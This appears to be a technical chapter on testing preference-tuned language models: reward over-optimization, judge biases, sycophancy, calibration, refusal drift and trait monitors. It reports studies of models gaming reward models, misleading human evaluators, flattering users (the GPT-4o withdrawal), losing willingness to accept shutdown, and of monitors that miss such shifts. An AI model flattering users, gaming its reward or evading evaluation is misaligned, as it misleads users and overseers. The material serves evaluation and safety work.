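The pattern also appears in newer kinds of training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes an experiment in which the reward came from rubrics, or lists of criteria for a good answer. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%.

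### The same curve without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but too much optimization can still make a model's answers worse. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarize forum posts. They used DPO, IPO and a third loss called SLiC, each with seven values of β. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. Win rates rose with KL divergence and then fell. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fit the curves well, though a quadratic in $d$ fit about equally well.

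The runs that moved furthest from the starting model usually did best after only a quarter of the data. Even a single pass over the data can therefore be too long, and a developer who saves only the final checkpoint may miss the best one. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, over-optimized almost immediately, while the largest was less prone to over-optimization and showed little or no decline with IPO.

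Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to the gap in coverage described earlier. The loss is computed only on the answers in the preference data, so a model can fit that data while moving much of its probability to answers nobody compared.

### How much divergence the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how far a model can usefully move for a given amount of preference data. In a simplified mathematical model, they prove that

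$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

$\Delta$ is the gain in true reward, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true reward among possible answers, $K$ is the limit on KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that suit a given request. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, increasing it further can't raise this ceiling.

If $p$ is 0.01, then 10,000 comparisons support a KL divergence of about 5.3, and 100,000 support about 7.6. Ten times as much data adds only 2.3 to the useful budget and raises the ceiling on the gain by about a fifth. Nobody can measure $p$ for a real model, so the formula doesn't give a safe setting. It does suggest that a developer who collects ten times as many comparisons should loosen the limit slightly, not tenfold. (The theorem shows that further movement stops helping, but not that it does harm.)

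To test the formula, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on the square root of $\log M$ accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the best gain. A curve based on $\log M$ itself accounted for 99.0%, and one based on the square root of $M$ for 80.3%. This is strong evidence that the gain grows slowly, but it does little to settle the exact formula. The experiments also selected or reweighted answers that a model had already written instead of training a language model, and the preferences came from the gold model rather than from people.

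### How to test a win rate

The developer has to compare answers to tell whether a particular run has gone too far, because no formula can determine this. The test needs requests that appear in neither the preference data nor the reward model's training data, ideally from real use. The starting and tuned models answer each request under the same settings.

The judge should not be the reward model or the model that labelled the preference pairs. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) cites studies in which language models used as judges favored their own answers and those of models trained on data from models related to the judge. If a GPT model labelled the pairs, a judge from another company is a better choice, though it may still share some of the GPT model's biases.

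The judge should see each pair in both orders. Suppose that in 100 comparisons the two models each write the clearly better answer 30 times, and the other 40 pairs are so close that the judge picks whichever answer comes first. If the tuned model's answer always comes first, it wins 70%. Averaged over both orders, it wins 50%. A simple rule is to count a win only if the judge picks the same answer in both orders, and a tie otherwise.

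Some judges also give a different verdict when the same pair is repeated in the same order. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that the rate of changed verdicts differed about 40-fold between judges. Repeating about a hundred comparisons shows whether a two-point gain is larger than the judge's inconsistency.

Some of the comparisons should go to people who don't know which model wrote which answer. With 200 blind comparisons and a 60% win rate, the 95% interval runs from about 53% to 67%, which is enough to confirm a large gain but not a small one. Human verdicts can also be unreliable. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from preference data (*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, 2026), the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Wu secretly swapped people's choices in an experiment (*Aligning to Illusions*,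 2026), and they failed to notice 91% of the swaps. It therefore helps to let raters declare a tie and to show them some pairs twice. The reasons they give afterwards are weaker evidence, since people may defend a choice they never made.

### A 60% win rate that comes from length

Preference tuning often makes answers longer, and many judges like long answers. The table shows two invented tests of 500 requests, both with an overall win rate of 60%.

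| Tuned answer, compared with the starting model's | Requests | Wins in test A | Wins in test B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 300 | 210 (70%) | 180 (60%) |
| About the same length | 150 | 75 (50%) | 90 (60%) |
| Shorter | 50 | 15 (30%) | 30 (60%) |
| All | 500 | 300 (60%) | 300 (60%) |

In test A, the tuned model has no advantage when the answers are about the same length. The longer answer wins 70% of the time whichever model wrote it, so the whole gain could come from length. In test B, the gain is the same at every length.

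With only 150 matched pairs, the 50% in test A has a 95% interval of about 42% to 58%, so a modest real gain is still possible. About 1,000 matched pairs would narrow the interval to 3 points either way. The requests that produce answers of similar length may also be unusual, perhaps because they ask for short facts. The developer can avoid this problem by drawing several answers to every request from each model and comparing the two, one from each model, that are closest in length.

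The other approach is to correct for length statistically. AlpacaEval is a widely used chat test with 805 requests and a language model as judge. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a version that estimates what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), Huang, Xia and colleagues report that their training method raised the ordinary win rate by 5.2 to 8.0 points but the length-controlled rate by only 2.9 to 6.1.

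The estimate becomes unreliable if nearly all of a model's answers are long, because there is then little data on its short ones. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval does not check for this, and suggests prompting the model for shorter or longer answers to get the missing data. The correction also doesn't change individual verdicts, so a developer who reads through the wins will still find some that came from padding.

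Judges differ in how they treat length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five on pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other. Three favored the longer answer, Claude leaned toward the shorter one, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. A developer can run the same test by padding some of the starting model's answers without adding information and checking whether the padded answers win more often.

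Length control can also hide a real improvement, because the extra length sometimes makes an answer better. In *Judging the Judges*, each of the five judges chose a complete answer over a truncated version of it at least 88% of the time. It makes sense to report win rates with and without length control, and to have people read the answers where length seems to have decided the result.

Length bias does less harm when none of the models being compared is consistently wordier. *AudioJudge* (2025) found that models judging spoken answers preferred the longer of two equally rated ones, but this barely changed the ranking of systems. If tuning lengthened most of a model's answers, however, length bias can favor the tuned model over its starting point. Adding a length penalty to training does not remove over-optimization, since Rafailov and colleagues still saw win rates rise and then fall when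 they tried one.

### Warning signs that need no gold reward

New judgments take time, so a signal that can be computed during training is useful. The reward model's accuracy on unseen pairs is a poor one. Wu found that corrupting between a sixth and a third of the preference labels halved the strength of the reward signal but left this accuracy almost unchanged.

A better signal is disagreement among several reward models. If they agree about the starting model's answers but increasingly disagree about the tuned model's, tuning has probably led the model to give answers that the reward models' training data don't cover. Averaging their scores also helps, because an answer then can't score well just because one reward model overrates it.

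Both uses depend on the reward models making different mistakes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, start from a standard formula for the error of an average. With $J$ reward models whose errors have variance $\sigma^2$ and average correlation $\rho$,

$$\text{Var}(\bar e) = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

Averaging four reward models would halve the typical error if their errors were independent. In Afrin and Shihab's tests on real models, a panel of four was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56 between their errors. With errors that correlated, averaging reduces the typical error by only 18%.

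Disagreement among the reward models doesn't reveal errors they all share. If all four give two extra points to any answer with bullet points, they will agree about a badly reasoned list, and their average score for it will be two points too high. Afrin and Shihab prove that you can't distinguish this case from one in which the answer really is two points better by using the scores alone. You need outside evidence, such as a program that checks whether the answer is right.

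Reward models built on the same pretrained model tend to share errors. Afrin and Shihab cite work by Eisenstein and colleagues, who found that ensembles of reward models were more useful when their members differed before reward training. Even models that differ in this way can share errors, because they usually learn from the same human comparisons.

In one test, a small language model wrote 32 answers to each school mathematics problem, and reward models chose one. Using five reward models together instead of one reduced the inflation of the chosen answer's score by 0.107 but raised the share of correct choices by only 2.8 percentage points. The language model solved only 3% of the problems in a single attempt, so the reward models had few correct answers to choose from.

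A reward model's internal representation of answers can also help detect over-optimization. *InfoRM* (2024) trains the reward model to compress each answer into a compact vector before scoring it. The method then groups the vectors for the tuned model's answers into clusters, measures the distance from each cluster's center to the nearest answer from the starting model, and adds up these distances, weighted by the number of answers in each cluster. A sudden jump in the total suggests over-optimization and gives the developer a point at which to stop tuning. The total grows with the number of answers, so each checkpoint needs the same number.

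*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) instead measures how unusual each answer is, using the Mahalanobis distance:

$$D(h) = \sqrt{(h - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu)}$$

Here $h$ is the answer's vector, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the starting model's vectors. The formula measures distance in standard deviations. If the starting model's vectors have a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another, a shift of 0.5 is ordinary in the first direction but extreme in the second.

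In the experiments, answers that exploited the reward model consistently appeared as outliers. But an answer can also be unusual because tuning worked. If the starting model never asked clarifying questions and the preference data taught it to, those questions might look like outliers too. An alarm is therefore a reason to read the outlying answers before deciding to stop. The method also depends on the compact vectors that this kind of reward model produces, so it may not work with an ordinary one.

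### When people approve wrong answers

Human raters can share the reward model's weaknesses, since it learned from people like them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on questions with known answers. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and in the other it wrote a program. Evaluators had three minutes for each question and ten for each program. They received a bonus for correct verdicts and did not know which model they were judging.

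| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on similar arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on general chat preferences | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two easiest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

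Correctness barely improved in any of the three set-ups. To make the comparison fair, the last two columns cover only items that both models got wrong. In the first set-up, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of the tuned model's answers, which is worse than chance. They spent slightly longer on the tuned model's programs and wrote more tests for them, so they weren't trying less hard. The tuned model's invented evidence was more convincing, and its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed the simple tests people wrote.

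The training had major flaws, so this result is not the serious warning about human win rates that it would otherwise be. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) found that the training code cut off the passages after about 500 tokens, although they averaged about 5,000. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the questions could no longer be answered from what remained. The reward model received none of the passage, so it could reward arguments only for sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time, a problem that counting the answers would have exposed.

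They then repaired the set-up for the general chat reward model by using full passages, a newer language model and written reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original set-up. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, so the choice of model or the written reasoning must also have mattered.

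Wen and colleagues replied in an online version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argue that developers with limited computing power often cut text, and that real raters don't have time to check long documents. The second point is fair, since reading one of these passages would take about a quarter of an hour and the evaluators had three minutes. But the evaluators' time limit doesn't justify hiding most of the passage from the answering model, because a model that can't find the right answer can improve only by becoming more persuasive.

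The critique is convincing on the question task, so the experiment is poor evidence about what ordinary RLHF does. But Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, so no one knows whether people would approve more of the repaired model's wrong answers. The programming result is less affected. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect. The programming result is still a good example of approval rising by 14 points with almost no gain in correctness.

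### Telling substance from surface

The most informative tests change an answer's style and its content separately. Besides length, Huang and colleagues list formatting, stock phrases and emojis among the features that models exploit. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, argue that such features are easier to produce than better reasoning and often earn the same score. A developer can have an editor put both models' answers into the same plain style, check that the meaning hasn't changed, and repeat the blind comparison. If the tuned model's win rate was 60% and stays near that, it has probably learned something about content, whereas a drop to 50% means people preferred its presentation.

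In the opposite test, the editor keeps the style of the tuned model's answers but puts an error into some of them, such as a wrong dose, a false date or a faulty step. If raters still choose these answers as often, the win rate is weak evidence of accuracy on that kind of request. On requests with checkable answers, the developer should also report how often raters approved wrong ones, as Wen and colleagues did, and give raters enough time to check.

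People sometimes have good reason to prefer an answer for its presentation. They may choose a recipe with numbered steps because it looks organized or because it is easier to cook from, and a quick comparison can't distinguish the two. Asking people again after they have used the answer can show which reason applies. If cooks still prefer the numbered recipe after making the dish, the format was part of what they wanted. *RLHS* (2025) trained a model on feedback that took simulated later outcomes into account. In a human study of shopping decisions, this model did better than one trained with ordinary RLHF, both on ratings given in hindsight and on how well the purchases served people.

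## Flattery, overconfidence and changed refusals

Users can like a model's answers even as it starts to agree with their mistakes, sound overconfident or refuse the wrong requests. The model may still write fluently and keep its benchmark scores, so each of these harms needs its own test. OpenAI learned this in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, four days after starting to release it.

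### The GPT-4o withdrawal

The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear even when that made its answers less accurate or its advice worse. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had combined several changes, involving user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and fresher training data, that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The company's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The thumbs-based reward is the most likely cause, but this is unproven, because OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment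 and neither account reports an experiment that removed one change at a time.

The new model generally did well on OpenAI's offline tests, which cover areas including mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. But OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of its release tests measured it. The company chose the users' approval over the testers' impressions and launched the model.

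The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed, because it largely measured whether users liked the answers, and the model had just been trained on the thumbs signal to give answers users liked.

OpenAI finished the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

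OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems with behavior, such as deception or personality, even when A/B tests look good. It said it would give hands-on testing more weight, let some users volunteer to try models early, and list known limitations in release notes. In its first account, OpenAI also said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction when it used feedback.

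### Does the answer survive disagreement?

A basic sycophancy test starts with questions that the model answers correctly. The developer asks each one again with a wrong suggestion in front of it, such as "I think the answer is B." In a separate run, the developer lets the model answer and then objects, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The score is the share of correct answers that the model abandons. If the model answers 80 questions correctly and abandons 20 of those answers after the objection, the score is 25%.

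The same test should include cases where the model's answer is wrong and the user suggests the correct one. Otherwise, a model that never changes its answer would get a perfect score while ignoring every valid correction.

A low score can also come from confidence alone. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separate how firmly a model holds its answer from how far a suggestion moves it. With $p_0$ for the probabilities before the suggestion and $p_s$ for those after it, they define

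$$\text{push} = \log\frac{p_0(\text{own answer})}{p_0(\text{suggested answer})} - \log\frac{p_s(\text{own answer})}{p_s(\text{suggested answer})}$$

Suppose a question has two options, and the starting model gives the right one a probability of 80%. A suggestion that lowers the log-odds of the right answer by 2 cuts this to 35%, so the model switches. If tuning had raised the initial probability to 99%, the same drop in log-odds would leave it at 93%. The tuned model would keep its answer, although the suggestion changed its log-odds by the same amount.

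Yao and colleagues measured this in 13 versions of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, at stages from pretraining to release. All the pretrained models already gave some weight to a claim in the prompt, and they gave more weight to a professor's claim than to one from a stranger who was usually wrong. Merely mentioning an option, as in "One of the listed options is B", had at least half the effect of the professor's opinion, so part of that effect was not deference. A developer should include a neutral mention like this as a control.

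When the user objected after the model had answered, pretrained models mostly kept their answers, while every version with later training gave them up more often. Among these later versions, "I think the answer is B" changed 12% to 52% of correct answers when it came before the question, and 61% to 100% when it came as a reply. In several models, the reply overturned confident answers almost as often as uncertain ones. A test that only puts the user's opinion before the question would miss most of this effect.

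Preference tuning was not always responsible. In the Tülu 3 models, supervised fine-tuning produced the version that gave in most easily, and DPO then made it firmer. In the OLMo 2 models, the problem grew at each stage. (The study used multiple-choice questions and only one objection, so longer arguments may turn out differently.)

### How preference data rewards agreement

Besides leaning toward supportive answers, raters may favor ones that repeat a mistake they share with the user. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this makes a tuned model more sycophantic. Suppose the user has stated a false belief, and the starting model agrees with it in a share $p$ of its answers. For the ideal RLHF model, that share changes by

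$$\frac{p(1-p)}{Z}\,\big(m_{\text{agree}} - m_{\text{correct}}\big)$$

Here $m_{\text{agree}}$ is the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over answers that agree with the user, $m_{\text{correct}}$ is the same average over answers that correct the user, and $Z$ is the average over all answers. (The paper defines β the other way up, and the formula here follows the convention used so far.)

Tuning adds few agreeing answers when the starting model almost never gives in. If agreeing answers score just 0.2 points higher and β is 0.1, tuning raises their share from 20% to 65%, but from 0.1% to only 0.7%.

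The average reward can wrongly predict whether tuning will make a model agree more often. Suppose every correction scores 0, while nine in ten agreeing answers score −0.1 and the tenth scores +0.4. Agreeing answers average −0.05, but at β = 0.1 the formula still predicts more of them, because the exponential gives so much weight to the few that score high.

A developer can check before training whether a reward model gives higher scores to sycophantic answers. For each of many prompts containing a user's mistake, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. When they used a reward model to pick the best of several answers, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

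Reading the preference pairs for flattery may not be enough. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) traces sycophancy in an OLMo 3 model to the DPO stage. Removing up to 60,000 suspect examples reduced the sycophancy only slightly, although the same filtering worked well against other unwanted behaviors. Six other methods that learn from both good and bad answers, including IPO and SimPO, produced at least as much sycophancy as DPO.

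### Trust measures before and after RLHF

A model's habit of agreeing can also distort tests of other qualities. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, tuned three Pythia models and Llama 7B on Anthropic's comparisons of answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. They tested each model before fine-tuning, after supervised fine-tuning, and after either RLHF or DPO.

| Measure | Test | Change over all the training | Where most of it arose |
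|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Recognize 983 immoral actions as wrong | Misses fell from 56.8% to 38.3% (RLHF) or 40.3% (DPO) | Both stages |
| Toxicity | Continue about 1,200 provocative sentence openings | No clear change | Slight rise, then a fall |
| Stereotypes | Agree or disagree with 1,152 biased statements | Agreement rose from under 40% to over 80% | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Truthfulness | Answer 817 multiple-choice questions | Accuracy fell by 25% on average | Supervised fine-tuning |
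| Privacy | Keep personal details secret in 1,800 conversations | Leaks rose by 12% on average | Preference tuning |

Li and colleagues suggest that the models agreed with more stereotypes because they had learned to agree with users. The same habit might explain why they improved on the ethics test, which asked whether an action was against human morality. Every action in that test was immoral, so "yes" was always the right answer, whereas it was always wrong in the stereotype test. A model that said "yes" more often would therefore do better on the ethics test and worse on the stereotype test. Adding some acceptable actions to the ethics test, and some statements that reject a stereotype to the other, would show whether this had happened.

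People often cite the paper for the claim that RLHF makes models less trustworthy, but two of the three declines it reports arose mainly before preference tuning began. The third decline, an increase in privacy leaks, is better evidence against preference tuning itself. The models tested are also small and old by current standards.

### Does confidence match accuracy?

A model is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. A developer can ask the model to state its confidence or measure the probability it gives to its answer. The usual score is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The developer sorts answers into groups by confidence and compares each group's accuracy with its average confidence:

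$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

$N$ is the number of answers and $n_b$ is the number in group $b$. Suppose the starting model gives 50 answers with 90% confidence, of which 45 are right, and 50 with 50% confidence, of which 25 are right. Its ECE is zero. The tuned model gets 72 of the 100 right but is 95% confident in every answer, so its ECE is 0.23. It is two points more accurate but harder to use safely. If a company sends any answer with less than 80% confidence to a human checker, 5 of the starting model's errors go unchecked, compared with 28 of the tuned model's.

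ECE doesn't measure whether a model gives its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones, so it helps to check that too. If the tuned model claimed 72% confidence in every answer, matching its accuracy, its ECE would be zero, but a user couldn't use that confidence to tell good answers from bad ones.

Training after pretraining often damages calibration badly. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) compares pretrained models with their released versions on 22,267 factual questions. Expected calibration error rose from 0.017 to 0.264 in Mistral Nemo 12B and from 0.018 to 0.262 in Llama 3.1 8B. The pretrained models made only 38 to 104 high-confidence errors each. They usually gave low probabilities to answers they got wrong, while the released versions often gave an invented answer a probability of at least 95%.

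Those comparisons measure the combined effect of all the later training. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) isolates the effect of the training method by training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on identical data in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning gave well-calibrated confidence, while DPO and reinforcement learning made calibration worse. This fits DPO's tendency to keep widening the margin between the preferred and rejected answers. But the preference pairs were unusual because the rejected answer was a random wrong label or, in two of the tasks, an empty string. Ordinary preference data might do more or less damage.

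Common benchmarks don't discourage overconfidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that most of them score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer. A model with a 30% chance of being right therefore gains 0.3 points on average by guessing. The paper also cites evidence that models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as a user's, so a before-and-after test has to present answers in the same format both times.

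### Refusals in both directions

A refusal test needs dangerous requests and harmless ones that look similar. For example, "Which cleaning products are unsafe to mix?" is harmless, but a request for help poisoning a neighbor with the fumes is dangerous. Suppose a model refuses 180 of 200 dangerous requests and 20 of 200 harmless ones before tuning, then 160 and 40 after. The total is still 200, but the model has become less safe and less useful, so the two rates need to be reported separately.

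The marker also has to read the whole answer, because a program that looks for "I'm sorry" would record a refusal even when the answer apologizes and then gives the instructions. A model might also stop refusing because it now misunderstands the request, which makes its answers less useful but not necessarily more dangerous.

Razin and colleagues' experiment showed that training on pairs that favor refusals doesn't guarantee more refusals. Refusals can also fall when the training data has nothing to do with danger. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Jerry Kaplan trained two models on correct medical advice. (Kaplan teaches at Stanford and is not the Anthropic scientist mentioned earlier.) Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate on dangerous requests fell by 19 percentage points. Qwen3.5-9B's rate fell by 31 points with its step-by-step reasoning off.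 With reasoning on, it fell by 9 points, which was within the noise.

These comparisons were unplanned, and the test had only 35 requests. It could reliably detect only drops of about 11 to 23 points, depending on the comparison. A developer who tests with so few requests could easily miss a 10-point fall in safety.

### Kaplan's instrument for shifts in disposition

A model's disposition is its tendency to behave in certain ways, such as accepting human oversight. This can change after deployment even if the model's name stays the same. Kaplan cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed.

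Kaplan wanted a test whose own error was known. The first set has 30 questions that test whether the model turns down resources or influence its task doesn't require. The second has 30 that test whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each question comes in six wordings. The third set is the 35 dangerous requests. A separate language model sorts the answers into categories, one of which counts as aligned.

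Kaplan created shifts of known strength by supervised fine-tuning on 6,000 medical questions, not by training on preference pairs. The share of harmful answers ranged from 0% to 100% across models, while the amount of training stayed the same. Comparing each model with one trained only on correct advice separates the effect of harmful content from the effect of fine-tuning itself.

The error analysis began with a null test, in which every model answered every question twice. The true difference between the two sets of answers is zero, so any measured difference is noise. On the questions about resources, the measured difference was typically about 3 points. The 95% interval excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, as expected by chance.

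Kaplan calculated the uncertainty by resampling whole questions, because six wordings of one question are not independent tests. The smallest shift the test would detect 80% of the time was 2.8 standard errors, or about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on and 6.5 to 11 points for the noisier models. Halving that minimum would take four times as many questions. A better judge would help little, because the judge caused only 2% to 16% of the noise and most of the rest came from randomness in the models' answers. When Kaplan found no shift, an equivalence bound showed how large a shift the test could have missed.

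The table shows the change in aligned answers about resources, in percentage points, compared with the model trained on correct advice.

| Harmful share of the advice | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

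The Qwen model trained on 75% harmful advice would have passed the test with reasoning on, but it did 30 points worse with reasoning off. Just 256 tokens of reasoning were enough to hide most of this shift. Training on correct advice did not make either model less aligned on these questions, although it did reduce refusals.

Part of the reason may be that the training answers contained no reasoning, so they changed the model's direct answers more than its reasoned ones. Many preference pairs also lack reasoning, so it makes sense to test a preference-tuned model both with and without reasoning, although nobody has shown that preference tuning hides shifts like this.

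An average over many traits can also hide a shift in one of them. In a preliminary run with seven traits, the overall score fell by 2.6 points, well within the noise, while the score for turning down resources fell by about 18 points. The study used only two small models. Its questions also looked like test questions, so it can't rule out that a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test.

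### Predicting traits from internal activity

Persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025, are a way to look for changes in traits without grading the tuned model's answers. According to Lambert, a persona vector is the difference between a model's average internal activity when it shows a trait and when it doesn't, and software can extract it from a plain description of the trait.

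To get a vector for flattery, a developer tells the starting model to flatter in some runs and to be frank in others, then subtracts one average from the other. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) uses 20 prompts with five wordings of the instruction, and a judge model checks that the answers show the trait and make sense. Call the resulting vector $v$, and let $\bar h$ be a model's average activity on a fixed set of neutral prompts. The shift along the trait is

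$$s = \frac{(\bar h_{\text{tuned}} - \bar h_{\text{start}})\cdot v}{\|v\|}$$

Suppose the activity has two numbers and the flattery vector is (2, 0). If tuning moves the average from (1.5, 2.0) to (2.1, 2.9), the shift toward flattery is 0.6, and the change of 0.9 in the second number doesn't count.

In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested how well such readings predict behavior. They fine-tuned four models on harmful and harmless data, which produced 468 checkpoints, and counted the 217 with more than 6% of scored answers misaligned as dangerous. A single persona vector for "evil" missed 3.7% of the dangerous checkpoints but raised false alarms on 25.5% of the safe ones. A monitor that combined seven traits, including honesty, sycophancy and power-seeking, missed 1.8% and raised false alarms on 2.0%. Training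 loss missed 47.0% of the dangerous checkpoints.

The monitor raised the alarm before the behavior crossed the threshold in only four of 24 dangerous runs. It did so at the same checkpoint in 16 runs and afterwards in the other four. It also needed recalibrating for some models. The main version missed every dangerous checkpoint when applied unchanged to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Refitting it on that model's own runs reduced the share missed to 16.4%.

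Internal readings also respond to training that does no harm. Using Nghiem and colleagues' software, Kaplan found that training on correct medical advice shifted Qwen's power-seeking reading, and that harmful content then added a further shift about half as large. Yet the model trained on correct advice did not seek more power in its answers. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) suggests why. It compares 24 copies of a Qwen model, each trained toward a different trait, and finds that about half of the internal shift was common to all of them. Even copies trained toward opposite traits shifted in partly the same direction.

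A reading from one tuned model is therefore hard to interpret without one from a similar run on harmless data. Repeated runs also help, because two of Kaplan's runs that were identical except for the random seed gave readings that differed by up to about 20% of the full shift. All of these tests used supervised fine-tuning, so a developer would have to check the readings against the behavior of preference-tuned models before relying on them.

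## Running the checks in order and knowing how often they are right

A small team can't run all the available checks on every checkpoint, and each check sometimes indicates damage in a healthy model. The team therefore needs an order for running the checks and a rule for deciding which positive results to trust.

Testing usually takes less compute than training, but still a substantial amount. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026), Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues tuned models of several sizes with many combinations of learning rate and β. For an 8-billion-parameter model, one DPO run on about 259,000 pairs took roughly 105 GPU-hours, and testing its checkpoints on eleven benchmarks with two judges took about 33 more. At 4 billion parameters, the best settings produced a model that would beat the starting model in an estimated 73% of comparisons, but the worst settings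 made the model worse, which a team that skipped testing could miss.

### What to save before training

Every check compares the tuned model with the starting model, so the team should keep an exact copy of the starting model, its chat template, its system prompt and the sampling settings. Storing the starting model's answers to all the test requests also saves time.

The preference pairs and the tests should use the same prompt as the finished product. Tang first trained a customer-service model without the planning prompt it would later run with, and its average task score fell from 0.349 to 0.296.

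Software versions belong in the same folder. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes a bug in Hugging Face's training library that produced wrong gradients while the loss and reward curves looked normal. A contributor found it only by comparing the code with a published specification. The bug affected a reinforcement learning method, not DPO, but it shows that such errors may not show up in training logs. A team that has recorded its versions can at least work out later which of its models such a bug affected.

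Before training, the team also sets aside some preference pairs and divides its test questions into a selection set, for comparing checkpoints, and a reserved set, for the final choice. It also decides how large a drop in each ability it will accept.

It is also worth running the whole suite on two sets of answers from the starting model, a rehearsal like Kaplan's null test. Both sets come from the same model, so any alarm is false. This shows the noise from sampling and marking, but not the variation between training runs.

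### What to watch during training

The team plots the rewards for preferred and rejected answers as separate lines, along with the entropy and update size that Hugging Face's software also logs. It saves about ten checkpoints and runs a short test on the answers each one generates.

Training scores alone can mislead. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) is a field account of runs on one or a few GPUs. In one run, a search agent's reward stayed at 0.50 while its accuracy on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. In another, the loss was zero on 70% of steps, although the model was still learning on the others. That model was trained on differences in reward between several answers to the same problem, so it learned nothing when they all scored the same.

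Verma also found that training scores trailed the model's real progress by roughly 50 to 100 steps, so a run whose score has been flat for ten steps may still be improving. But those runs used verifiable rewards, where a program checks each answer, so the figure may not apply to preference tuning. A team can estimate the lag in its own runs by shifting the training curve against the held-out curve until the two match best.

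For DPO, Mahadik and colleagues provide more direct evidence against relying on the loss. At each of five model sizes, they picked the settings with the lowest loss on unseen pairs. On average, the resulting models scored about halfway between the best and the worst on the benchmarks. At the smallest size, they ended up with the worst model for chat.

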